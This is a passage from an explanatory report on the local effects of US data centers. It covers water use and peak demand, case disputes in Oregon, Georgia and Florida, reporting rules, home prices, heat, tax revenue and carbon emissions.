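Mixing up the two kinds of water can greatly exaggerate how much data centers consume. TechRadar reported in September that data centers in seven states consume 10.4 million acre-feet of water, more than all the cities in California (Amir (2026), in *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water*). Data centers can't consume that much. It is about 3.4 trillion gallons a year, roughly 15 times Berkeley Lab's estimate for all US data centers, including the power plants that supply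 them, and more than twice what all the customers of US public water systems consume. The figure probably comes from Ceres' *Water Behind the Watts*, a report on power plants in the seven states that host about half of US data centers. It may include water that the plants return to rivers, or water used to generate power for customers other than data centers.

### A small share of the national total

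No agency measures how much water data centers use nationwide. Berkeley Lab's June 2026 update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), estimates that they used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 but has no new estimate for water. The most recent detailed water estimate, which Han and colleagues scaled up from company reports, is that data centers took in 68 to 79 million gallons a day in 2024, or 25 to 29 billion gallons over the year.

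Data centers used about 0.2% of the roughly 35,400 million gallons a day that public water systems supply, and about 0.03% of all the water that Americans take from rivers, lakes and aquifers, most of which goes to farms and power plants. Their share of the water that public water customers consume is higher, at a little over 1%, because data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they take in, while public water customers as a whole consume about 12%.

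These estimates suggest that data centers consumed about 19 to 22 billion gallons on site in 2024, close to Berkeley Lab's estimate of 17.4 billion for 2023. The Harvard study implies about 20 billion. These figures don't all come from independent data, but they are unlikely to all be wrong by a factor of ten.

Growth could change this. Han and colleagues project that by 2030 data centers will consume 60 to 110 billion gallons a year, or 4% to 7% of what public water customers consume, if each kWh takes as much water as it did in 2024. If the industry cuts its water use per kWh by 10% a year, the share would be about half that.

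Andy Masley argues in *The AI water issue is fake* that no reasonable forecast makes data centers a significant problem for access to water in the US, though he accepts that individual sites need careful planning. He's right about the national total, but some comparisons people use to make the same point are misleading. They don't help a utility decide whether it can serve a new data center, because most of the water they count doesn't come from public supplies. Estimates of the water in a hamburger include the rain that falls on feed crops, and according to Han and colleagues, less than 2% of the total for the meat may come from public water systems. Golf courses get only about a tenth of their water, or less, from drinking water supplies.

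### Why the hottest day matters more than the average

A water utility has to build its treatment plants, pumps and pipes for the day of the year with the highest water use. The peaking factor is the ratio of that day's use to the average day's use. For a whole community it is usually between 1.5 and 2.5. Han and colleagues found that data centers' peaking factors typically range from 3 to 10.

| Data centers | Peaking factor | Basis |
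|---|---|---|
| The Dalles, Oregon | At least 2.2 | Utility measurements for the zone around a site with cooling towers |
| A large site in Iowa | At least 6.5 | Monthly utility records, adjusted to estimate the busiest day |
| Prince William County, Virginia, all sites | 10 | Utility measurements in 2024 |
| A planned AI site in Wisconsin | More than 30 | The developer's request |

The Wisconsin site expects to use only about 23,000 gallons on an average day, little more than a large office building, but it has asked for 700,000 gallons on its hottest day. The gap is so large because hybrid cooling needs hardly any water until the weather gets hot. A developer can therefore quote an accurate annual average that is far below the capacity the utility has to build. If Project Tango's 100,000 gallons was a daily average, and its peak demand was 10 times that, the county would have needed to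 supply a million gallons on the peak day.

Han and colleagues estimate that evaporative cooling for 100 megawatts of servers needs a peak supply of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day, and more in hot climates. Many utilities don't have that much to spare. Systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average surplus of 0.84 million gallons a day in the most recent national survey, which is 20 years old.

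If the utility can't expand, the data center has to use dry cooling or go elsewhere. West Des Moines Water Works in Iowa decided in 2022 to consider new data centers only if they could significantly reduce their peak use. If the utility does expand, somebody has to pay for it. In Leesburg, Virginia, a technology company agreed to pay $25 million for improvements to supply about 640,000 gallons a day. Columbus, Ohio, raised water rates by 18% this year while expanding its system, partly because of data centers. E&E News' *Thirsty data centers fuel local angst over water infrastructure* also mentions a semiconductor plant, a growing population and worsening drought.

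One farmer gave drought as a reason to support Durham County's pause. Bigger pipes don't help when the reservoir is low, and a user's effect on the supply then depends on how much water it doesn't return. City homes consume only 5% to 15% of the water they take in. The rest goes down the drain and, after treatment, usually returns to a river, where towns downstream can use it. A data center that took in 100,000 gallons a day and evaporated 75% of it would draw as much water from the pipes as 500 homes, but would remove as much from the river basin as about 3,750 homes.

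### The Dalles, Oregon

The Dalles has some of the best public records of any city with large data centers, and they show a steep rise in Google's water use. Google used 355 million gallons in 2021, or 29% of the city's water, according to WaterWatch's *Google’s Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*. In 2025 it used nearly 550 million gallons, up 26% from the year before (OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026)). That is about 1.5 million gallons a day, the amount used by 7,500 homes.

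Everyone else in The Dalles used roughly 850 million gallons in each of those years, so Google accounts for nearly all the growth. The figures don't suggest that other customers had to cut back. But the city needs more water mainly because of Google, unless it expects demand to grow for other reasons.

The Dalles wants to take over federal land in the Mount Hood National Forest so that it can expand its reservoir. The mayor, Richard Mays, said that Google was "really not a factor in this at all." But the city's 2024 water plan projects that an unnamed industrial user will need at least a million gallons a day, about what Google was already using (OPB, *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more*, 2026). City officials called the story inaccurate. Ehrlich's response, *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate* (2026), cites a 2021 agreement that guarantees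 Google a certain amount of water each year for two new buildings. The city may well have wanted a bigger reservoir anyway, but it's hard to believe that Google, its largest customer, had no effect on how much water it needs.

### Fayette County, Georgia

Quality Technology Services (QTS) used more than 29 million gallons of water at its data center construction site in Fayette County, south of Atlanta, before the county billed it for the water. This was well above the peak limit in its plans (E&E News' *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water*). A story spread that the data center had secretly taken 30 million gallons, which is roughly true, and that its neighbors' taps ran weak while it did so.

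QTS doesn't seem to have hidden anything, though. Fayette County's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026) explains that the county was replacing its meters and had failed to link some to the new billing system. QTS paid the bill, at twice the normal rate. The company says the water was for construction, not cooling, and The Citizen's *Behind Fayette’s QTS Water Controversy* reports that there were 8,000 workers on the project. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how much water the data center will use once it's running.

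It's less certain whether the site affected anyone's water pressure. Residents of one subdivision complained of low pressure throughout 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The county says QTS had no effect and used less than 1% of the system's production over the past year. But sources disagree about how long the unbilled use lasted. The head of the water system thought it was about four months, which would mean about 240,000 gallons a day, or 1.4% of production. TechRadar's *One of the biggest data center projects in the US* gives 15 months, which would mean about 64,000 gallons a day.

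Neither amount should have strained a system with 5.5 million gallons a day of unused permitted capacity. But water pressure in a neighborhood also depends on its pipes, and the county gave no pressure readings. The timing was still bad, because the county had asked residents to stop watering their lawns.

### Newton County's muddy wells

The best-known water complaint against a data center comes from Beverly and Jeff Morris, whose well water turned brown. They live across the road from Meta's campus in Newton County, Georgia. In the spring, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez held up a jar of the water at a congressional hearing and said the only difference between it and clean water was "a data center."

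The Morrises and three other families have now sued Meta. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* (2026), they allege that clearing, blasting and excavation disturbed the aquifer and filled their wells with silt. Building a large warehouse or digging a quarry could do the same damage. The families don't claim that the data center used up their water. If they are right, the harm is real, but it is a reason to regulate blasting and test nearby wells, not to limit cooling water.

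Meta denies responsibility. It commissioned a study that found groundwater flows away from the families' properties, and it says the local utility supplied all the water for construction and operation. If so, the site's water use can't have drained their wells directly. But the study doesn't settle whether blasting damaged the wells, because Meta paid for it and is defending itself in court. Neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor the state regulates private wells. The strongest evidence would be tests of the same wells from before construction began in 2018, if any exist.

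Published figures conflict on how much water Meta takes from the county's public supply. In 2026, WSB-TV, an Atlanta station, reported about 102,000 gallons a day, or 2% of the county's use. In 2025, the head of the county's water authority put Meta's share at about 10%, according to a New York Times article in The Spokesman-Review. If the county's total use was what WSB-TV's figures imply, 10% would be about 510,000 gallons a day. One figure may be an average and the other a peak, or Meta's use may have changed.

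The county is more worried about the data centers still to come. One project asked for about 6 million gallons a day, more than the whole county seems to use now, and a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water." Residents could also pay more even if they never run short. Han and colleagues report that the upgrades needed for new industrial users and other growth could raise local water rates by 33% over two years, compared with the usual increase of about 2% a year.

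### Where data centers use little water

Hillsboro, the technology hub that passed Oregon's first moratorium, has about 14 data center sites. Together they used 111 million gallons in 2025, or 1.76% of the city's water, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Data Center Water Use in Hillsboro* (2026). The average site used about 22,000 gallons a day, as much as 110 homes. Most sites use closed-loop systems, and the climate is mild. A solar panel factory that used to operate in Hillsboro used more water than all 14 combined. The city can treat 41.7 million gallons a day and needs about 30 million on its busiest day, so data centers haven't left it short of water.

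Water use varies enormously among Google's data centers. An air-cooled one in Pflugerville, Texas, consumed 10,000 gallons in a year, according to GIJN, an organization for investigative journalists. One in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used more than a billion gallons in 2024 (National Wildlife Federation, *Data Centers, Water, and the Strain on Local Resources*, 2026). Part of the difference must come from size, which Google doesn't report with the water figures.

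Industry groups often say that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. Their source is a 2024 study by Virginia's legislature, which puts a large office building's use at just under 7 million gallons a year, according to WSB-TV. The claim is about right for the average Hillsboro site, but 91% of the 65 facilities that Cooley and Shimabuku studied used more water than a large office building, and the median facility used nearly seven times as much. Both findings can be true, because Virginia has many ordinary data centers and the 65 belong mostly to big technology companies. But a claim based on ordinary data centers shouldn't reassure a county considering a 600-megawatt campus. Even by its developer's figures, Project Tango would have used as much water as five or six large office buildings.

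### Who has to report water use?

Residents usually can't check such claims, because few data centers have to publish how much water they use. Trygve M. notes in *Analyst Notes* (2026), an article for the data site USAFacts, that the federal government collects far less data on data centers than on farms or fisheries. In February 2026, the groundwater trade group NGWA reported that California and Virginia didn't track data centers' water use at all (*Texas regulators will require data centers to report water usage this spring*).

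Some large companies voluntarily publish their water use. Microsoft's 2026 sustainability data include figures for individual locations, which Cooley and Shimabuku combined with Google's 2025 report and other records. But the companies' reports don't show whether a location is one building or a whole campus, and they rarely include the cooling method or water use on the peak day. Google and Meta have promised that by 2030 they will replenish more water than they consume. Restoring a wetland or fixing leaks elsewhere in the river basin may be worthwhile, but it doesn't help a town whose pumps can't meet demand on a hot afternoon.

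Local governments have sometimes helped keep water figures secret. The Dalles fought The Oregonian for 13 months before releasing Google's records. Latitude Media traces Google's greater openness about water to that case. In Georgia, WSB-TV found that nondisclosure agreements kept the terms of data centers' water deals from the public. In September, Eugene, Oregon, banned its employees from signing such agreements (Urbano (2026), in *Data Centers*).

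Texas has gone further than most states by requiring data center operators to answer a survey from its water planning agency. The agency sent the survey to 341 operators in January, but only about 30% had answered by late August. Inside Climate News' *There’s No Comprehensive Mailing List for All Texas Data Center Operators* reports that officials weren't sure they had the right addresses. Failing to answer is a misdemeanor, but only local district attorneys can prosecute it.

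In a second, more successful Texas survey, run jointly with the state's utility regulator, 81 facilities reported taking in nearly 1.3 billion gallons of water, about three-quarters of it drinking water. The regulator found that 12 sites with evaporative cooling used nearly four times as much water per megawatt-hour as 45 sites without it. That fits what engineers would expect, but the 57 sites together used only about 37 million gallons, less than 3% of the reported total. Sites that didn't answer may also use more water than those that did.

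Governor Greg Abbott has since ordered penalties for data centers that don't report. In August he ordered an audit of projects waiting to connect to the grid, which requires developers to describe their water use and cooling. According to The Texas Tribune, projects that fail the audit are to be denied a connection, which is a much stronger incentive than a misdemeanor. State regulators also want lawmakers to make data centers register (Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in June that Abbott had recommended requiring the most efficient recirculating cooling systems and that Google had promised closed-loop air cooling for its new data centers. Parts of two existing Google campuses in Texas still use evaporative cooling.

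None of this will help a utility much unless companies report their use on the busiest day as well as the annual total.

### Can data centers contaminate water?

They can, mainly through the wastewater from evaporative cooling. When water evaporates, its minerals stay behind. A cooling tower that evaporates 74% of its water, the median in Cooley and Shimabuku's records, leaves the other 26% with almost four times the original concentration of salts. Operators also add chemicals to prevent corrosion and bacteria, and they have to drain some of this water regularly, usually to a sewage plant. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) warns that discharges can pollute and warm rivers. The risk depends largely on how the water is treated before it reaches the river, and on whether the sewage plant can handle the extra flow. In Hillsboro, all data center wastewater goes to a treatment plant.

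A closed loop releases much less water, but operators still flush it occasionally, and the flushed liquid may contain antifreeze or corrosion inhibitors. A leak or careless disposal could pollute groundwater, as it could at any industrial site.

In Palm Beach County, the argument was about PFAS, long-lasting synthetic chemicals, some of which researchers have linked to cancer. Christopher Ollson, a water expert from the University of Toronto, testified at the Project Tango hearing that any cooling water drained from the site would contain "no PFAS" and would be properly treated.

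That is plausible for an ordinary loop of water and antifreeze, which doesn't need PFAS. But some refrigerants and some of the fluids that companies immerse servers in count as PFAS under broad definitions. A refrigerant would be more likely to leak into the air than into the wastewater. Firefighting foam is another possible source. If the tap water already contains PFAS, evaporation will concentrate them, even if the data center adds none. Ollson's assurance therefore depended on equipment the unnamed tenant hadn't chosen yet.

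Opponents had no better evidence, since nobody seems to have published measurements of PFAS in data center wastewater. Hillsboro reports that it has never detected PFAS in its drinking water, but it tests water from the river before data centers use it, so the results don't show whether they add PFAS. A county could find out whether a particular site does by requiring the operator to list its coolants, refrigerants and firefighting foams, and to test the water entering and leaving the site.

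## What do data centers do to nearby land and homes?

Large data centers have probably lowered the value of nearby homes slightly. Estimates of the loss near the bigger sites range from about 1% to 7%, but none of the studies covered here separately measures the effect on homes close enough to hear one. Data centers can also warm the air downwind by a few degrees Fahrenheit. But they take up little land by national standards, and some pay a lot of tax.

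### Light or heavy industry?

Palm Beach County's plan for growth divides industry into light and heavy. Light industry, such as warehouses, laboratories and media production, is "not likely to cause undesirable effects, danger, or disturbance upon nearby areas." Heavy industry, such as junkyards and asphalt plants, may send dust, noise, vibration or light beyond its own property line. The Project Tango site allows only light industry. If a hyperscale data center counts as heavy, the county can't approve one there under the current plan, whatever conditions the developer accepts.

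Palm Beach County's staff had classified data centers as light industry because the work happens indoors and the county's nuisance rules cover any outdoor equipment. Ernie Cox, the project's manager, made the same case at the July 2 hearing. "It's buildings full of computers," he said, and the crowd laughed, according to Stet News. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group representing a local alliance, wrote to the county that AI data centers are not light industry. Zoning Commission chair Christopher Kammerer said the project was likely "heavy industrial," according to WLRN's *Battle over AI data center developments in Palm Beach County* (2026).

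The opponents had the better argument for a site of this size. The plan defines light industry by what crosses the property line, and much of a data center's noise comes from cooling equipment that has to release heat outdoors. Staff also conceded that they would have recommended denial without their long list of conditions, WLRN reported, and ordinary light industry shouldn't need such a list. Still, a carefully built data center might meet the definition, and the asphalt and concrete plants that Project Tango would have replaced are clearly heavy industry.

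The moratorium gives the county time to write rules for a third category, and the draft already lists large-scale data centers as a separate use.

Miami-Dade County classifies data centers as "telecommunications hubs," which need no new permission on industrial land. A 150,000-square-foot data center is going up in the Westview neighborhood, and nobody notified residents because the land was already zoned industrial, according to the Miami Herald's *As data center backlash grows in Florida*.

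### Would warehouses be better neighbors?

The Project Tango site's zoning also allows warehouses, distribution centers, factories and recycling centers. Any of these could run all night, because the site is more than 250 feet from the nearest homes.

Warehouses would probably bring more traffic than data centers. County staff expected 593 vehicle trips a day from Project Tango's 1.03 million square feet of data center and 2,886 from its 2.35 million square feet of warehouses. At the warehouses' rate per square foot, the data center space would generate about 1,270 trips a day, about twice as many as expected.

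But the data center figure doesn't fit the developer's promise of 600 jobs, in three shifts of 200. If the employees all drove alone to and from work, they would make 1,200 trips a day, nearly as many as the warehouse workers and trucks. Either the traffic estimate was too low or the jobs estimate was too high. The staff's totals also don't separate trucks from cars, although trucks are louder and do more damage to roads.

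### The 850-foot setback

Staff proposed a 1,750-foot buffer, made up of the 850-foot setback, where only warehouses could stand, and the 900 feet between the site's eastern edge and Arden's homes and school. Elsewhere in their report, staff say the gap to Arden is 1,150 feet, including a wildlife corridor, a canal and a berm. That would bring the total to 2,000 feet. Both totals exceed the 500 to 1,000 feet that staff found in other places' rules. By the usual rule for how sound fades with distance, the setback would have made the noise at Arden about 6 dB quieter than if the same equipment had stood at the property line.

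The setback might not have lasted. WPB Logistics, which also wanted to build data centers, had a contract to buy 75 acres along that eastern edge. Stet News pointed out that the company would have had to persuade county staff to lift the restriction.

The buffer was designed for Arden, but the Loxahatchee National Wildlife Refuge, part of the northern Everglades, lies south of the site. Staff required shielded lights to protect the refuge. The developer's June sound study measured existing noise there but didn't predict how much the data center would add. Earthjustice warned that heat from the site could feed algae in canals that supply Everglades restoration projects. The county's conditions would have required the developer to haul away used cooling water, so most of the heat could have reached the canals only through the air. That makes a large effect on algae less likely.

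### How much land do they use?

Project Tango would have put 600 megawatts and the warehouses on 202 acres, or about a third of an acre per megawatt. Much of the site was already industrial, and staff found that the project wouldn't affect any native vegetation.

Campuses on open land can be much larger. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) lists Meta and Google sites in Nebraska that each cover about 900 acres of former farmland. Even if all of the roughly 700 data centers under construction in May were that big, which they aren't, they would cover about 630,000 acres, or less than 0.1% of the roughly 880 million acres of US farmland.

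As with water, the national share is a poor guide to a particular county. In Frederick County, Maryland, developers bought 2,100 acres in 2021 for a single campus. In December 2025, the county council limited data centers to a zone of about 2,600 acres around it. That was roughly half the area previously open to them but 1,000 acres more than the planning commission had recommended. Opponents collected more than 20,000 signatures for a referendum. Data center companies challenged the petition, and Maryland's Supreme Court kept the question off the ballot, according to Nachman.

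Data centers also cluster. The National Association of Realtors' *2026 Data Center Impact Report* (2026) maps 1,474 data centers across 251 counties, with 213 of the centers in Loudoun County, Virginia. In Ashburn, they have filled virtually every undeveloped gap near some neighborhoods, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). One Virginia resident told the paper there were data centers, generators, power lines and substations "as far as the eye can see."

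Power lines can take up more land than the data center they serve. A large transmission line may need a corridor 200 feet wide, or about 24 acres per mile, so nine miles would cover more land than the Project Tango site. Farmers can usually still use the land under the wires, but utilities have to keep tall trees out, so a line through a forest requires a permanent clearing. Project Tango would probably have needed fewer new lines than most sites because a power plant and several transmission lines are next to the site.

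The land needed to generate the electricity varies even more. Solar farms that produce as much electricity in a year as Project Tango would use at full load would cover very roughly 14,000 acres, about 70 times the area of the site. A gas plant would need a tiny fraction of that.

### What happens to home prices?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about home prices, partly because they studied areas of very different sizes. George Mason University's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) covers sales in Northern Virginia. Liu's Princeton thesis, *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (2026), covers Virginia and Texas. The Close's *New Research Offers Mixed Findings on Data Centers and Home Values* (2026) summarizes a national study of hyperscale sites. RISMedia, a real estate news outlet, reported on an analysis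 by the listings site Realtor.com, and Brookings published a comparison of counties.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| George Mason University | 2023 home sales, by distance from a data center | Higher prices closer to data centers |
| Liu | Homes within 1.5 miles and homes 5 to 10 miles away, before and after completion | No clear effect overall, but 1.3% to 1.8% lower near mid-size and large sites |
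| Hyperscale study (The Close) | Homes near hyperscale openings nationwide | 6.8% lower, fading out beyond about 9 miles |
| Realtor.com (RISMedia) | 43 ZIP codes that gained a large data center in 2019–2025 and similar ones that didn't | No real difference |
| Brookings | Counties before and after their first large data center, and control counties | 2% to 5% higher |

The George Mason result is the weakest evidence about what a data center does to a home's value, because the researchers used a single year of sales and couldn't see what the same neighborhoods were worth before the data centers arrived. They did adjust for factors such as distance to a Metro station and to industrial land, and they had expected homes farther from data centers to be worth more, according to FXBG Advance's *Home Values and Proximity to Data Centers*. Data centers need good roads and reliable utilities, which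 homebuyers also like. Keith Waters, one of the researchers, attributes the result partly to those amenities and adds that many people don't know the data centers are there.

Liu's method deals with this better because it compares how prices changed near a data center with how they changed a few miles away, so the result isn't distorted if the land near the site was always more expensive. Rents also fell near the larger sites, by about as much as prices, which suggests that people found those places less pleasant to live in. A loss of 1.3% to 1.8% on a $400,000 home is $5,200 to $7,200.

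That may be an underestimate. Liu measured the change when a data center was completed, but buyers can react years earlier. Bryan Cornell, who lives behind the golf course in Harford County, Maryland, considered selling his home because of a rumor. If the hyperscale study is right that prices fall as far as nine miles away, many of Liu's comparison homes had also lost value, so comparing against them would understate the loss.

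Noise can't explain a fall in prices nine miles away. Power lines, construction traffic or worry about what might come next could explain some of it. Hyperscale companies may also have chosen areas where prices were already growing more slowly. These problems make the 6.8% figure less convincing than Liu's smaller one, although the 6.8% figure covers the kind of site most of the moratoriums are about.

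House prices can rise across a county while falling next to the data center. Alvarez and colleagues also found that house prices were 2% to 5% higher in counties where data centers grew, which they attribute to increased economic activity. But Brookings estimates only 100 to 200 extra jobs in a typical county, which seems too few to explain that increase except in the smallest counties. Some of the increase may come from growth that would have happened anyway.

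None of this shows what happens to homes within earshot. Only a ninth of the area within 1.5 miles of a site is within half a mile of it. If homes were spread evenly and only those within half a mile lost value, an average loss of 1.5% across the whole area would mean that those homes lost an average of 13.5%. There is no evidence that losses are distributed this way, but Liu's average doesn't rule it out. Data by ZIP code or county is even less likely to reveal such a loss. Researchers could look for it by comparing sales within half a mile of large sites with sales one or two miles away, using data that starts before the developer announced its plans.

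Realtor.com also found that neighborhoods with a data center kept 66% of their for-sale listings over the three years after it opened, compared with 43% elsewhere. This could be good news, as RISMedia presents it, since builders were putting up more homes there. It could also mean that more neighbors wanted to leave or that their homes took longer to sell.

Future data centers will have fewer neighbors. Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?* reports that the typical large data center opening in 2026 has 32 homes per square mile around it, down from 116 in 2017. That works out to about 230 homes within 1.5 miles, compared with 820 in 2017. The new locations also tend to have lower incomes and fewer lawyers, so residents may find it harder to fight a project or win compensation.

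### Do data centers warm their surroundings?

In spring 2026, news outlets reported that data centers create "heat islands" stretching six miles. The claim came from *The data heat island effect*, a paper that used satellite readings from 2004 to 2024. It found that land surface temperatures rose by an average of 2°C (3.6°F) after data centers began operating, and by as much as 9°C in extreme cases. It estimated that more than 340 million people were affected.

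Land surface temperature is how hot the ground, or whatever covers it, would feel to the touch. On a sunny day, a parking lot can be far hotter than the air above it. Masley argues that the satellites mostly detected new buildings. Each satellite reading covers at least about 62 acres. If roofs and pavement 20°C hotter than grass replace the grass on a tenth of that area, the average rises by 2°C even though the remaining grass is no warmer. A supermarket would have the same effect. Fortune (2026) reported that some independent researchers made a similar criticism.

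Masley also checked whether waste heat could explain the warming. A 100-megawatt data center's heat, spread over a circle with a radius of one mile, comes to about 12.5 watts per square meter. Keeping the ground 1.5°C warmer, the increase the paper found at that distance, would take at least 15. The heat wouldn't be enough even if all of it went into the ground, and Masley assumes only 2% to 5% would.

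This objection is convincing for most data centers, but less so for the largest. A 600-megawatt site gives off six times as much heat as a 100-megawatt one, so by Masley's method it could warm the ground by up to about 0.3°C. He also can't explain why temperatures jumped when the data centers opened instead of rising gradually during construction. Waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either, because operators usually add servers over months or years. Comparing data centers with warehouses of the same size would show how much of the warming comes from the buildings alone.

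The evidence that data centers warm the air is better. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes a study that measured air temperatures upwind and downwind of data centers around Phoenix. At four sites, air from the cooling equipment was 14 to 25°F hotter than its surroundings, and neighborhoods a third of a mile away were 1.3 to 4°F warmer, according to Construction Dive, a trade publication.

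An effect of that size is plausible. If a light breeze of 3 meters per second carried away all the heat from a 600-megawatt site in a layer of air 100 meters deep and a kilometer wide, that air would warm by about 3°F. But hot air rises and mixes, so people on the ground might feel much less warming, especially on a windy day.

A third of a mile is 1,760 feet, almost exactly the buffer that staff proposed for Arden, so the setback wouldn't necessarily have kept the heat away. But Arden is east of the site, and South Florida's winds usually blow from the east, so they would have carried most of the heat away from the homes. The dry cooling that made Project Tango's low water use possible would also have put more heat directly into the air than evaporative cooling, which releases much of its heat as water vapor.

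### What do local governments gain in tax?

Data centers can pay a lot of tax because the servers inside are expensive. Project Tango's developers valued their plans, including the warehouses, at $34.5 billion. At $4.50 per $1,000 of taxable value, about Palm Beach County's recent rate, that would bring the county roughly $155 million a year. The figure is probably optimistic. Servers lose much of their value within a few years, so the revenue would shrink unless the tenant kept replacing them.

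Virginia has the most experience with this revenue. Officials there credit data centers with lowering homeowners' tax rates and paying for schools, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. JLARC, the state legislature's audit agency, found that data centers supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in five places where the industry was established. Some local governments had greatly reduced their tax rates on computer equipment to attract data centers, which left them with less revenue.

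Elsewhere, homeowners may not see a tax cut. Realtor.com found that tax rates on homes within three miles of a large data center dipped for two years after it opened, then rose from 1.73% to 1.85% of the home's value, while rates in comparison areas fell slightly (Houston Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*). On a $400,000 home, that increase is $480 a year. This is a reason to doubt promises of lower taxes, but data centers may not have caused the increase, since growing towns often spend more on schools and roads.

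The gains could still be much larger than the neighbors' losses. If Arden's 2,300 homes were worth $600,000 each, their owners would lose about $25 million in total from a 1.8% fall in value, and about $94 million from a 6.8% fall. Even a third of the projected revenue, about $52 million a year, would exceed the larger loss within two years. But the revenue would go to the whole county, while Arden's owners would bear the loss unless the county or the developer compensated them.

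## What do data centers do to climate goals and local air?

Data centers add to carbon emissions when power plants burn more fuel to supply them, which happens most of the time in most of the United States. By the usual accounting, they were responsible for about 5% of the carbon dioxide from US power plants in 2024, and the new gas plants that developers plan to build could make that share much larger. Their effect on local air depends mainly on whether a site generates its own power. Satellites measured about 50% more nitrogen dioxide around the gas turbines that supply one xAI data center near Memphis in the spring and early summer of 2026 than in the same months of the two previous years.

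### Which power plants run because of a data center?

When a data center switches on, the extra power tends to come from gas or coal, because wind, solar and nuclear plants usually produce all they can already. PJM's *Emissions* defines marginal emissions as those from producing the last megawatt on the system. The marginal emissions rate is a better guide to what a new data center adds than the average for the whole grid, which includes plants that would have run anyway.

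The table shows both for a constant 100-megawatt load, which uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. The emission factors for gas and coal are 2023 figures from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) page *How much carbon dioxide is produced per kilowatthour of U.S. electricity generation?* The grid average is EIA's figure for 2024.

| Source of the power | Pounds of CO2 per megawatt-hour | Metric tons of CO2 a year |
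|---|---|---|
| Average US grid | 785 | 312,000 |
| Average gas plant | 960 | 381,000 |
| Average coal plant | 2,310 | 918,000 |

The gas figure is about what 83,000 typical American cars emit. It covers only the carbon dioxide from burning the fuel, not the methane that leaks from wells and pipelines. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* assumes a leakage rate of 2.3%. At that rate, methane would add roughly a quarter to the climate effect of gas over 100 years, and much more over 20.

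Over several years, the effect also depends on which power plants companies build. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) modeled the US power system with between 10 and 150 gigawatts of new demand, first with only the plants that existed in 2024 and then with new ones allowed. The added power was dirtier than the existing grid average in both cases, but up to 24% less so when the model could build plants. With 25 gigawatts of new demand, it built 11.3 gigawatts of solar and 7.5 of gas, but beyond 50 gigawatts it built mostly gas.

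The model finds the cheapest power system under current policy and doesn't require anyone to buy clean power, so a company that insisted on new wind or solar could cause lower emissions than the model projects. Still, using the grid's average emissions probably makes new data centers look cleaner than they are.

### How much have data centers emitted so far?

No agency measures the total carbon dioxide emissions from powering US data centers. Berkeley Lab estimates that they used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. At the grid's average emission rate, that comes to about 68 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, roughly 5% of power-sector emissions and 1.4% of all US energy emissions. If gas plants had supplied all of the electricity, the total would have been about 84 million tons.

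Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed estimate, but only for the largest sites, in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*. They matched 403 hyperscale data centers to the power plants in their grid regions and estimated that the sites accounted for 37 to 54 million tons of carbon emissions between May 2024 and April 2025, with a central figure of 45 million.

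That is probably too high. The central figure implies 545 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, but the study attributes only 15% of the electricity to coal and 38% to gas. With EIA's emission factors, that mix would give about 325 grams per kWh and a total of about 27 million tons. The study's figure for PJM, 535 grams, is also well above the 368 that Naden's *Locational Marginal Emission Rates* uses for the same grid. Both figures may be high because the study divided emissions by the output of fuel-burning plants alone. It describes the PJM rate as a "combustion" intensity, and its rate of 440 grams for Oregon, which has abundant hydropower, is hard to explain otherwise. If the study did this, its finding that hyperscale sites use power 48% dirtier than the national average is also unreliable.

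Emissions from US power plants rose by 58 million tons, or 4%, in 2025, according to EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026). EIA names data centers as one cause of higher electricity demand, along with factories and a hot summer. But most of the rise in emissions came from a shift from gas to coal. Coal generation grew by 85 terawatt-hours while gas generation fell by 64, a net increase of 21 terawatt-hours from fossil fuels. If gas had supplied that net increase, emissions would have risen by about 9 million tons.

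Data centers may still have slowed the shift away from coal and gas. Wind and solar generation grew by 87 terawatt-hours that year, enough to replace a good deal of coal and gas if demand had stayed flat, but nearly all of the new clean power went to meeting rising demand.

### Planned gas plants and postponed coal closures

By mid-2026, developers were planning 189 gigawatts of gas plants to power US data centers directly, nearly twice as much as six months earlier. This count, cited in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), comes from Global Energy Monitor, which tracks energy projects. If developers built all of these plants and ran them constantly, they would emit about 720 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, almost half of what the US power sector emits now.

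That won't happen, because many of the projects are early proposals and turbines are scarce. But even a tenth of it would roughly double the 2024 emissions of all US data centers, as estimated from the grid average. Nearly half of the proposed equipment is engines or simple turbines, which burn more fuel per kWh than a modern combined-cycle plant because they waste their exhaust heat instead of using it to generate more electricity.

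Utilities have also postponed closing coal plants. In 2025, Georgia's regulator approved a plan that lets Georgia Power run a coal unit at Plant Scherer well past its planned 2028 closure, and the utility expected most of its growth to come from data centers. *Distribution and Management of Datacenter Load Decoupling* (2025) describes similar delays elsewhere. Most of the emissions from these delays are still to come, and they're difficult to attribute to data centers alone, since utilities may keep an old plant open for reliability or because of federal policy.

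### Why buying clean power may not cancel the emissions

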